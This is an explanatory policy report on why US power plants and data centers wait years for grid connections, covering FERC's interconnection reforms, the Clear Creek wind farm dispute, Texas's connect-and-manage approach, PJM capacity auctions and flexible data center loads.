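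Electricity would grow more slowly at first, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder expects generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. The first doubling amounts to about 19 percent a year, compared with the less than 2 percent a year that the EIA forecasts for American electricity use through 2027. But he counts those years from the point when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and he thinks current systems are not close, so a developer who needs a transformer in 2028 can't count on this growth.

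Relying on AI to remove limits on AI is also somewhat circular. If power shortages slow AI's progress, they also delay the automated factories that would end the shortages. The problem is less serious for permits and engineering studies, since existing computers could handle a great many documents.

The weakest premise of the industrial argument is that governments will permit the construction. Davidson and Hadshar accept that even the first stage will depend on regulation and on how quickly people adapt. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so some state would allow it, and a state that banned the robots would see its neighbor get rich. In an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

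This kind of relocation already happens on a small scale. Holbrook and colleagues report that xAI put a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi officials let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, and opponents are now challenging that decision in federal court. Developers can build a data center wherever it is welcome, but a transmission line between two cities has to cross the land between them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. The form of government would matter much less if consent were easy to buy or avoid.

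### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that the waits are long and that AI companies have a great deal of money. They disagree about five questions:

- **Do rules or missing wires cause the wait for a grid connection?** The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress, and the figure later reached 55. If procedures are to blame, regulators and better software could bring it down quickly. If the grid has run out of room, a faster study only tells the developer sooner which lines somebody must build.

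- **Can developers win consent, or go where they already have it?** Optimists point to friendly states and to what a rich company can offer a town. Those who expect delays to persist think opposition will spread as construction does.

- **How fast can equipment factories expand?** Advance payments might persuade manufacturers to build new plants within a few years. They might also raise prices for everyone while manufacturers, remembering the last bust, expand cautiously.

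- **Does on-site power add to the supply?** It clearly helps some companies start sooner. At a larger scale, it may only move them from the line for a grid connection to the lines for turbines, pipelines and air permits.

- **Which steps can AI shorten?** It can already draft and check documents. The dispute is over how much of the total wait consists of such work, and how much consists of construction, legal deadlines and people who have not agreed.

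## Power plant queues: are the waits caused by rules or by missing wires?

The median power plant that began operating in 2024 had waited 55 months since its developer asked for a grid connection. Rand and colleagues also measured the last part of that wait, from signing the interconnection agreement to starting operation. Its median was 35 months for plants completed in 2024, up from 19 months in 2015 and 11 in 2007. The 55- and 35-month figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but more than half of the wait now seems to come after the interconnection studies end.

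Faster studies can't shorten the time a plant waits for utilities to build the network upgrades that the studies call for. A different rule might, if it let plants run before those upgrades were finished. Rules and missing wires are hard to separate as causes, because the rules of a connection study determine which wires count as missing.

### How a connection study works

Every major American grid operator follows roughly the same procedure for studying a proposed plant. *Tenaska Clear Creek Wind, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Childs, 2024), an appeals court opinion about one wind farm's bill, describes the version used by SPP, which runs the grid in parts of 14 states from North Dakota to Texas. Engineers first use a model of peak demand without the new plant, called the base case, to calculate how much power flows over each line and transformer. Then they add the plant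 and repeat the calculation, which is called the transfer case. Because electricity spreads over every available path, a plant can affect lines far from its own site. If some of those lines belong to a neighboring operator, that operator does a study too.

Suppose a line can safely carry 500 MW and carries 490 MW in the base case. A new 200 MW plant sends a tenth of its output over it, which raises the flow to 510 MW and overloads the line. The developer has to help pay for a stronger line only if the share of the plant's output that flows over the line meets the operator's threshold. This developer would owe part of the upgrade cost if the threshold were 5 percent but nothing if it were 20 percent, even though the line would still be overloaded in the model. SPP sets its threshold according to the service the developer has requested, with a stricter test for firm service.

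Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came when developers saw the resulting cost estimate, according to Works in Progress. Each withdrawal can change the estimates for plants later in the queue, because the model for each plant includes the earlier plants and the upgrades their developers are expected to pay for. If an earlier developer drops out, engineers remove those upgrades from the model, and the later plant may overload a line that the upgrades would have strengthened. There may also be more room on the grid without the earlier plant. Engineers have to rerun the study to find out, and they may have to do so again if the new estimate leads another developer to withdraw.

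### A wind farm's bill

Tenaska, an energy company, wanted to connect its 242 MW Clear Creek wind farm in northwest Missouri to a local cooperative's network. The cooperative found that the wind farm might also affect lines operated by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), so Tenaska asked SPP for a study in August 2018. SPP expected the study to take four or five weeks, but four years later it was still revising how much Tenaska would have to pay.

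| Date | SPP's estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | $31.2 million | First study |
| February 2019 | $16.3 million | Revised study |
| April 2019 | $33.5 million | Last estimate before the restudy |
| November 2020 | $763 million | Restudy after other projects withdrew |
| December 2020 | $106.8 million | Updated restudy |
| March 2021 | $99 million | Updated restudy |
| March 2022 | $88 million | New restudy on FERC's orders |
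| August 2022 | $102 million | Amended restudy |

Tenaska began construction in the spring of 2019, when it thought the studies were ending. By November it had built 50 turbines and committed $266 million. SPP then announced that it would repeat the study because several projects ahead of Clear Creek had withdrawn. SPP had also left 4.5 GW of earlier projects out of its model. Utility Dive reported that the wind farm was already running by the time the estimate settled at $99 million. That was about $410 per kilowatt of capacity. The average for onshore wind is $218, according to Berkeley Lab figures in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*.

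Tenaska complained that some of the lines had been overloaded before its wind farm connected, and that other companies would benefit from the upgrades. Under FERC's policy, a developer pays for any upgrade the grid would not need without its project. FERC ordered a new restudy because SPP had used newer planning models for Clear Creek than for similar projects, but it let SPP charge for the upgrades. The court upheld that decision in July 2024.

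By then, Tenaska had switched from firm to non-firm service to avoid bankruptcy, and it no longer owed the $102 million. The wires had not changed. Tenaska had given up the right to deliver its power when the lines were full, so SPP no longer required the upgrades. Clear Creek is an extreme case, but it shows that a shortage of wires can depend on what the operator has promised the plant.

### Most requests come to nothing

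At the end of 2025, developers were asking to connect 2,061 GW of power plants and storage, 10 percent less than a year earlier. The figure comes from the 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, Berkeley Lab's annual survey, as summarized by the American Public Power Association. Requests for gas plants rose by 86 percent, to 253 GW, while solar and wind each fell by 19 percent and storage by 16 percent.

Developers will not build most of the capacity in the queues. Of the capacity for which they requested grid connections between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75 percent. In the regions with data, the plants that were built took more than five years from request to operation.

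The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a summary of a proposed law, gives a different completion rate, 19 percent. It counts projects, whereas the 13 percent counts capacity. Suppose developers propose eight plants of 100 MW and two of 600 MW, and build only two of the small ones. That is 20 percent of the projects but only 10 percent of the capacity. Rand and colleagues found that small projects do tend to move faster, with those under 20 MW typically getting through the studies in about half the time larger ones needed.

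Some requests in a queue were never separate plants, so a low completion rate doesn't mean the queue stopped all the plants that weren't built. In August 2026, Interconnection.fyi found five requests of 1.3 GW each that had entered the queue on the same day in 2023 at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the Northwest. Two were for the same substation and left the queue together, which suggests one developer was testing several versions of a single project.

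Withdrawals after a signed agreement are harder to dismiss, because the developer has already paid for studies and knows the cost of the connection. Developers have historically withdrawn more than 40 percent of the capacity that reached this stage. Zhang and Talley (2026), in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, count about 488 GW with signed agreements at the end of 2025. About 50 GW began operating that year. If 40 percent of the signed capacity drops out, the rest would take about six years to complete at that rate. So the country as a whole is not short of approved projects, although a particular region or developer may be.

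The wait may have started to fall. The median was 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. In February the same firm had put the 2025 figure at 5.9 years, so the drop could be 0.7 or 1.1 years, depending on which figure is right. Most plants that opened in early 2026 applied around 2021, before the main federal reform, so the reform can have helped them only in the later stages.

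Developers who withdraw from the queue are doing so sooner. Those who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Withdrawing earlier saves them money and clears the way for other projects, but it doesn't itself connect any plants to the grid.

### What FERC changed

Under rules that FERC adopted in 2003, grid operators studied requests one at a time in the order they arrived. Developers paid a modest, refundable deposit, and operators only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on schedule. Because a place in line cost little, developers had reason to request several and keep the one with the lowest upgrade bill. Each request they later dropped could force operators to restudy the projects behind it.

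In 2023, FERC replaced this system with Order 2023. Grid operators must now study requests in clusters and give priority to projects that are ready. Developers must put down larger deposits, show that they control their sites, and pay withdrawal fines that grow as the process advances. Operators have 150 days to complete the main cluster study and owe developers late fees if they miss the deadline. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld all of these rules in *Advanced Energy United v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, over objections from grid operators and clean energy developers. The operators had argued that they would pay for delays caused by developers and neighboring utilities. The developers objected that, at a late stage, they could withdraw without a fine only if their estimated upgrade costs had at least doubled.

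Studying plants in a cluster should make restudies less disruptive. If one plant out of 50 leaves, the others share its part of the cost, and the engineers may not need to change the design much. But if many leave at once, the remaining developers can still face a large cost increase.

Order 2023 also changed the rule that hurt Clear Creek. When a plant may affect a neighboring grid, the neighbor must now apply the standard for non-firm service, even if the plant has requested firm service from its own operator. Under this rule, SPP would probably have billed Clear Creek much less. But a developer whose bill from a neighboring grid rises sharply still has no special right to withdraw without a fine, because FERC declined to create one.

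### Why the queue shrank

Changes in the queue have varied greatly by region (Wilson, 2026, *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, an analysis for S&P Global).

| Grid operator | Queue in 2023 | Queue in 2026 | Under Order 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 424 GW | 31 GW | Yes |
| CAISO (most of California) | 363 GW | 182 GW | Yes |
| MISO (Minnesota to Louisiana) | 241 GW | 271 GW | Yes |
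| SPP | 131 GW | 172 GW | Yes |
| ERCOT | 245 GW | 421 GW | No |

Changes in queue size are weak evidence that the order worked. The two largest queues shrank under it while the queue in ERCOT, which it doesn't cover, grew, but the queues in MISO and SPP grew too, even though it covers them. PJM's queue shrank after it stopped taking new requests for study in 2022 to deal with its backlog, so old projects left and no new ones replaced them. After PJM reopened, the first new cluster had 617 projects with nearly 169 GW of capacity when its study began in September, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

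PJM also told developers who had applied in 2022 and 2023 to apply again. In May 2026 it removed 353 of the old requests, totaling 43 GW. Some of those developers may have reapplied, and measuring their waits from the second application would make PJM look faster than it was.

Lost tax credits are another explanation for withdrawals from the queues. A 2025 law required solar and wind projects to start construction by July 4, 2026, to claim federal credits. Withdrawals rose from 283 GW in the first half of 2025 to 450 GW in the second. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes the rise partly to the tax law and partly to large clusters in MISO and SPP reaching the point where developers had to commit more money or leave. S&P Global (2026) likewise attributes the decline of solar, wind and storage to both policy changes and the removal of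 speculative projects.

Berkeley Lab's totals suggest that the tax law was not the main cause. Developers withdrew more than 700 GW in 2024, before the law existed, and more than 750 GW in 2025. Zhang and Talley estimate that only 440 to 590 GW was withdrawn in 2024, which would allow the law a larger role. By either count, developers withdrew hundreds of gigawatts before Congress changed the credits, most likely because deposits and site requirements had made speculation expensive. The tax law better explains which technologies left. Stricter rules for every developer would not by themselves have raised gas requests by 86 percent, though data centers' demand for power might have.

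The projects leaving the queue may not be the weakest. The consultancy Grid Strategies warns that developers may decide whether to stay based on how much risk they can bear. If so, a large company's mediocre project could outlast a small company's good one.

There is less evidence that the reforms have sped up approvals. In June 2026, the trade group Advanced Energy United found no sign yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). Schedules can still slip, and in November FERC had to approve further changes in MISO to prevent delays to clusters totaling about 125 GW (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). The best sign of progress is that CAISO, MISO, SPP and ERCOT each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.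 ERCOT did so without Order 2023, so federal reform can't be the whole reason for these records.

### Waiting for a turn and waiting for construction

PJM provides the clearest evidence that procedure alone can cause years of delay. In one group of projects that entered study in January 2024, the three rounds of system impact studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). That is about 15 months of study, during which the group shrank from 306 projects to 130. PJM designed its new process to take one to two years, but a developer who applied in 2022 waited about four years for it to start. In November 2026 PJM proposed studying power plants and large loads together in a single year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

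Most of the evidence for missing wires comes from later in the process. PV Tech reports that connection costs for completed projects were 44 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in the previous five years. Upgrade costs would not have risen so much if the grid had plenty of room and only the paperwork were slow. Power developers also named transmission construction as the leading cause of project delays in a survey that Works in Progress cites.

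Building wires takes up only part of the time between a grid connection agreement and a plant's opening. Solar projects completed in California since 2018 typically opened more than four years after signing their agreements. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to finding buyers for the power, getting permits and finishing transmission lines. Developers without a buyer may choose to wait.

A crowded grid also makes the paperwork slower. A new plant needs few upgrades when lines have plenty of spare capacity, so its withdrawal hardly affects other projects. But when every line is nearly full, each withdrawal can change the upgrade bills of many other projects, which then have to be studied again. The old rules worked tolerably while the grid had room, but they led to years of restudies once wires were short.

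### Texas and PJM

ERCOT uses an approach called connect and manage. A new plant can connect once its local equipment is ready, without having to pay for upgrades across the wider network. When lines reach capacity, ERCOT tells some plants to produce less and others, closer to the customers, to produce more.

Between 2020 and 2024, Texas (ERCOT) added about 43 GW of new generation this way and PJM added 18 GW, according to the Senate committee. PJM's grid is twice as big, so Texas added nearly five times as much relative to its size. ERCOT is also the only region where more than a fifth of the capacity that requested connection between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

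Non-firm service is also available outside Texas, but it saves almost no time there. Since 2010, requests for non-firm service outside Texas have taken an average of 35 months to reach an agreement, and requests for firm service about 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Requests in ERCOT took about 23 months. Two Duke University researchers quoted by pv magazine USA (2026) think a significant reason is that other operators study both services in much the same way and often charge similar amounts for upgrades. The option that rescued Clear Creek is therefore of limited use to most developers. This comparison is more informative than the totals for Texas and PJM because it suggests that offering non-firm service does little unless the operator also simplifies the study.

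Several other factors could explain the totals. In Texas, plants earn money by selling electricity, and prices can rise very high when power is scarce. PJM also pays plants for promising to be available at peak demand, and a plant with non-firm service can't collect those payments. Only 1 percent of the capacity in PJM's queue at the end of 2024 had requested non-firm service. Even if PJM adopted the Texas study method, few developers might want it.

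Texas also has a lot of sunny, windy and accessible land. Nearly all of ERCOT's territory is in one state with one utility regulator, while PJM's developers deal with more than a dozen. Texas had also built long transmission lines to its windy western counties by 2014. Customers across the state paid for those lines, and connect and manage worked partly because they were already there.

The 43 GW also adds less to reliable supply than 43 GW of firm capacity would. Much of it is solar, which produces nothing at night, and ERCOT can cut the output of any plant behind a full line. The Texas Tribune reports that developers have taken the best wind sites in West Texas and on the coast, and that congestion on the lines there now forces wind farms to reduce their output. According to Works in Progress, ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, though rapid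 growth in demand is partly responsible.

By a rough calculation, approving every project a year sooner would have closed only a small part of PJM's gap with Texas. PJM added 18 GW over five years, or 3.6 GW a year, so one more year's worth of plants would have brought its total to about 21.6 GW, still only half of what Texas added. The rest of the gap must come from more developers applying in Texas or more of them finishing. Connect and manage probably helped with both by sparing developers large and unpredictable upgrade bills, but so did good land, strong demand and existing lines. The comparison supports the view that rules matter a great deal, but it isn't enough to estimate how many gigawatts PJM would gain by changing them.

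### Britain's new order

Britain changed the order of its queue without waiting for new lines. The queue had grown to more than 700 GW, far more than the country could use. In April 2025, the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a plan for the grid operator, NESO, to stop offering connections in the order developers applied. Projects now have to be ready and fit the government's plans for how much of each technology the country needs by 2030 and 2035.

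The British rules go further than Order 2023, which doesn't specify what kind of plant developers should build. A British battery project with land and planning permission can lose its place in the queue because the plan already includes enough batteries. That frees room on the grid for other projects, but if the planners have misjudged what the country needs, it also delays plants that should have been built.

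Removing projects will shorten the British queue whatever caused the waits, so the better test is whether the remaining projects connect earlier than they would have under the old order. If they do so on existing lines, the old rules caused the delay. If most still have to wait for the same substations and transmission lines, the reform will have improved the selection of projects but left the waits much the same.

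### Fast tracks, auctions and a new kind of service

MISO, SPP and PJM have created temporary fast tracks for plants they consider urgent. PJM's track accepts up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, 2026). The first three projects accepted are two batteries and an upgrade to a gas plant (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects*, 2026). They total 2.1 GW and should open in mid-2029. This added capacity is useful but small compared with the 169 GW in the regular cluster.

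Whether fast tracks harm other developers depends on what is scarce. If it is engineers' time, ten extra studies do little harm to the others. If it is room on the lines, a favored plant takes capacity that another developer was waiting for, and developers in the next cluster pay for more upgrades. Grid Strategies thinks this is already happening, and that fast tracks strain the principle of open access, under which operators must treat all plants alike. Advanced Energy United (2026), which represents clean energy companies, complains that fast tracks have mainly benefited costly thermal plants, which mostly burn gas or coal. PJM's first selection, which included two batteries, is an exception.

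Chris Gillett, in Works in Progress, proposes letting developers bid for faster places in the queue. Everyone would enter the regular annual cluster, and the operator would run several small, quick clusters during the year for the highest bidders. Grid operators now choose fast-track projects by official criteria, but developers know things that officials don't, such as whether the neighbors are hostile or an endangered bird is nesting on the site. A developer who expected to lose a permit fight would bid less, so the faster places would tend to go to plants that could be built.

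A high bid can also reflect the bidder's wealth. A technology company that loses a lot of money for every month of delay could outbid a plant that would do more to lower other customers' bills. FERC imposed open access in 1996 because utilities could use their control of transmission lines to favor their own plants, and in an auction a large utility might pay to take its rivals' places in the queue. Rules on who may bid and a requirement that winners build their plants could limit that. But even a well-designed auction only determines who connects first, unless the grid operator spends the proceeds on new lines.

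Developers already pay to bypass the queue. A new plant can sometimes reuse a closed coal plant's grid connection, and Interconnection.fyi reports that the rights to these connections are becoming valuable. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, developers are turning a former coal station into a site that would supply up to 4.4 GW to data centers. The number of old coal plants limits this method, but it uses existing wires.

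The Senate proposal, the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act, would bring something like "connect and manage" to the rest of the country. Grid operators would have 180 days after it became law to propose a basic service that would connect plants quickly if operators could cut their output when lines are full. FERC would have 18 months to write a standard version. Since the existing non-firm service saves so little time, the law would work only if FERC made the new study much simpler and stopped operators from requiring the usual upgrades.

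Developers would also have to want non-firm service. In the organized markets outside Texas, 87 percent of requested capacity is for firm service, largely because plants need it to collect payments for being available at peak demand. Gillett suggests letting plants connect with non-firm service and apply for firm service later. A solar farm could then start earning money while the utility built the upgrades, and its owner would have more income to pay for them.

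A non-firm plant can be told to cut its output when the lines are full, so its value depends on how often that happens. If it has to shut down for 200 hours a year, a plant that could otherwise run all the time loses about 2 percent of its potential output. At 3,000 hours, it loses about a third, and lenders may refuse to finance it. Each new plant behind the same line adds to those hours, and existing plants there may lose sales too. Non-firm service is therefore most useful on a grid with spare capacity. Even there, the plant may have to shut down in the few hours when demand is highest, so a data center that relied on it would need backup power or have to cut its own use.

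## Connecting data centers: who waits, who pays and who is cut off first

Engineers study a data center's connection much as they study a power plant's, but they model added demand instead of added supply. If the grid has room, the utility may only need to build a substation, but otherwise the data center may have to wait for a transmission line. High-voltage upgrades often take 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and build, several times as long as a data center, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a comparison of Virginia and Texas.

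A utility's promised delivery date may also slip. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), describes a familiar pattern in which a utility agrees to deliver 500 MW in 2027, then postpones delivery to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers any sooner. Developers increasingly have to put up large deposits or promise to pay for new power plants whether or not they use them, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

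### More requests than data centers

A request for power costs little compared with a data center, so a developer may ask several utilities and build wherever power is available first. The Belfer Center calls the extra requests "phantom" projects. If a company needs 1 GW and asks three utilities, their combined totals show 3 GW of new demand. Engineers also spend time studying the two sites the company will abandon, which delays other customers.

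In late 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking more than 226 GW of requests to connect large loads, over two and a half times its record demand of about 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. All the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need only about 30 GW, so most of the Texas requests can't turn into working data centers any time soon.

Senate Bill 6, a Texas law passed in 2025, is meant to discourage speculative requests for grid connection. A customer that wants 75 MW or more has to pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. But it doesn't have to disclose a duplicate request in another state, such as Oklahoma, and in August 2026 the governor had enough doubts about the list of requests to order an audit.

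PJM plans from forecasts that its utilities help prepare, not from raw requests. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM later projected that data center demand would grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

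These forecasts can change quickly. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, told PJM to expect an extra 11 GW of demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. In autumn 2026, utilities lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of generating capacity in a special auction, but it may now buy as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The difference is about 4 percent of the capacity PJM needs, so a modest error in forecasting data center demand can create or eliminate a shortage.

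The size of the request list is therefore poor evidence that slow connections are holding AI back, but it does make planning harder for utilities. A utility that believes the requests may build equipment nobody uses. If it dismisses too many, it will be short of power when the real data centers open.

### What a capacity auction buys

A power plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. PJM therefore holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. It estimates the peak demand for that year and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Owners offer their plants at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity to cover that total. Every accepted plant in an area normally gets the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. The companies that supply electricity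 to customers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to them.

Power plants take a long time to build, so a small shortage can raise the price a great deal. The price across most of PJM rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The table also includes Dow Jones simulations of what the price would have been without the cap that PJM has since applied, as reported in an investor newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

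| Year, starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, secured 138,318 MW for $16.4 billion. That was 6,831 MW less than PJM wanted. Only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades, so several years of high prices had added very little capacity.

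Without the price cap, the bill would have been nearly $30 billion, but the extra money couldn't have gotten a large gas plant built in time. PJM held the auction less than two years before the plants had to be ready, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gas plant now takes at least four years to develop. Critics argue that the cap discourages investors from building, and a higher price might have kept some old plants open, brought in batteries or encouraged construction for later years.

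The capacity price hardly matters to a data center. At $28.92 per megawatt-day, 1 GW of capacity costs about $11 million a year, and at $325 it costs about $119 million. The higher amount is about 1 percent of revenue, even on the lower estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion a year. Households and factories in the region pay the same higher price without that revenue, so the cause of the increase is a political question.

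Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that oversees PJM's markets, attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025/26 to data centers. It calculated this by rerunning the auction without the demand from existing and expected data centers. Works in Progress gave the same percentage for what PJM would have saved by connecting more of the renewable projects in its queue.

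The two shares add up to more than the whole bill, but both calculations could be right. When supply is tight, either less demand or more supply would lower the price, so removing either cause would remove most of the increase. PJM had also begun to give many plants less credit for being available in extreme weather, which reduced the supply it could count. These calculations are useful for finding ways to lower the bill, but not for dividing the blame for it. They are also sensitive to the forecasts, because PJM buys capacity for data centers that don't exist yet.

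### Dividing the cost of new lines

Customers also pay for transmission. Under PJM's rules for a 500-kilovolt regional line, all zones share half the cost in proportion to their demand, and the zones expected to benefit most pay the other half. The Belfer Center cites an estimate by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis that West Virginia customers may pay more than $440 million for two projects that mainly support data centers in Virginia. The case for sharing costs is that a new line can make the whole network more reliable, but that case is weaker when the line is built because of a few very large customers in one county.

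Virginia has shifted more of the risk of unused capacity onto the large customers who reserve it. In November 2025, state regulators approved a rate class called GS-5 for customers of the utility Dominion that need at least 25 MW, effective in early 2027. These customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserve and 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity, even if they use less. A data center that reserves 100 MW but uses 30 MW in its first year would pay for 60 MW of generation and 85 MW of transmission and distribution.

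Data center operators proposed minimums of 50 and 75 percent, arguing that higher minimums would deter investment. Some deterrence is probably useful, since a developer with three possible sites will hesitate to sign three 14-year contracts. But if only some states adopt such terms, developers may go to the states that don't.

GS-5 doesn't protect customers from higher capacity prices, and it applies in only one state. In February 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary pledge by Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies to pay more of the cost of the power plants and grid equipment they need.

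### What FERC can order and what states decide

The federal government took up these problems in October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. The Energy Department asserted that FERC had authority over these connections, according to the law firm White & Case. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026), FERC concluded that a conventional rulemaking would be too inefficient and instead sent separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates on June 18, 2026.

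In the orders, FERC found that the operators' rules appeared unjust or discriminatory because they lacked clear terms for large loads. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would change them. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at high voltage. It asked for a standard application and study process and for agreements that would keep network upgrade costs from shifting to other customers. It also wanted new services for customers willing to limit their use of the grid.

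The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration had hoped (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that working through the operators' existing rules also protected FERC, for the time being, from lawsuits over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order didn't settle who would pay for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

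FERC claimed exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. States keep control over retail sales, which companies may make them, and where data centers may be built, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). A data center usually falls under both federal and state authority because it uses interstate transmission and is also a retail customer.

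On August 13, PJM proposed that data centers and other new loads of 50 MW or more be cut off first during shortages unless they brought their own new generating capacity. The rule would have started in June 2027. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for these customers in later auctions, so their demand would no longer have raised prices for other customers.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the commissioners found it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. They objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted by Gayed), but let it keep its 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads.

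In June, FERC encouraged services for data centers that chose to limit their electricity use, but PJM's August plan would have imposed limits on any new customer that didn't bring new capacity. A revised plan may therefore have a better chance of approval if customers volunteer for it, or if states decide who is cut off first.

A separate dispute concerns the special auction that may now shrink to 630 MW. At the end of September, FERC accepted the auction's basic design, including an average price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, but suspended it until February 28, 2027, to consider who should pay. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

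### One study for power plants and data centers

All six grid operators filed their answers to the June orders between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026). Under one of the most ambitious proposals, PJM would study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. Developers would also have to prove earlier that they were ready to build, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

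Studying new power plants and data centers together could reduce the number of grid upgrades. If a 400 MW power plant and a 400 MW data center connect at nearby substations, much of the power can flow straight from the plant to the data center. In separate studies, each might appear to need a stronger line to the rest of the network. Joint studies would also give states a clearer account of which upgrades the data centers had made necessary.

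Miller (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow connections for both power plants and customers. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers. A data center that drops out of a combined study could cause such delays by forcing restudies of nearby power plants, as departing plants already do. Many data center requests are speculative, so the plan will depend heavily on whether the earlier financial requirements remove those requests before the main study begins.

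A faster study would save a year at most. PJM says that new plants and lines are not being completed quickly enough, and that its planners can influence only how fast they study them. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, by about mid-March 2027. FERC must also decide on the other operators' filings and has left open whether to write rules for regions without a grid operator.

### Connecting sooner by using less at the peak

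A data center could avoid some of these waits by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained. It could run on batteries or backup generators, move work to another region, or pause some of its computing. The utility then wouldn't need to build enough capacity to meet the data center's full demand at those times.

The best-known estimate of how much room this would create comes from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and two colleagues examined hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 on 22 of the largest American power systems, which together serve about 95 percent of national peak demand. They assumed that each system could serve as much demand again as it had served at its past summer and winter peaks. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep the total below those peaks:

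cut in one hour = existing demand + new load − past peak

If the result is negative, nothing needs to switch off. On a system with a past peak of 100 GW and 5 GW of new data centers, in an hour when existing demand is 98 GW, the data centers would have to cut 3 GW and could keep using the other 2 GW. The researchers increased the new load until its cuts over a year reached a chosen share of the electricity it could have used.

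This method produced the estimates that Epoch AI cites, 76 GW of new load with a 0.25 percent limit on power cuts and 126 GW with a 1 percent limit. The estimate for a 0.5 percent limit was 98 GW. Under the 0.25 percent limit, the average cut lasted 1.7 hours, and the new load could keep at least half its power in nearly 90 percent of the affected hours.

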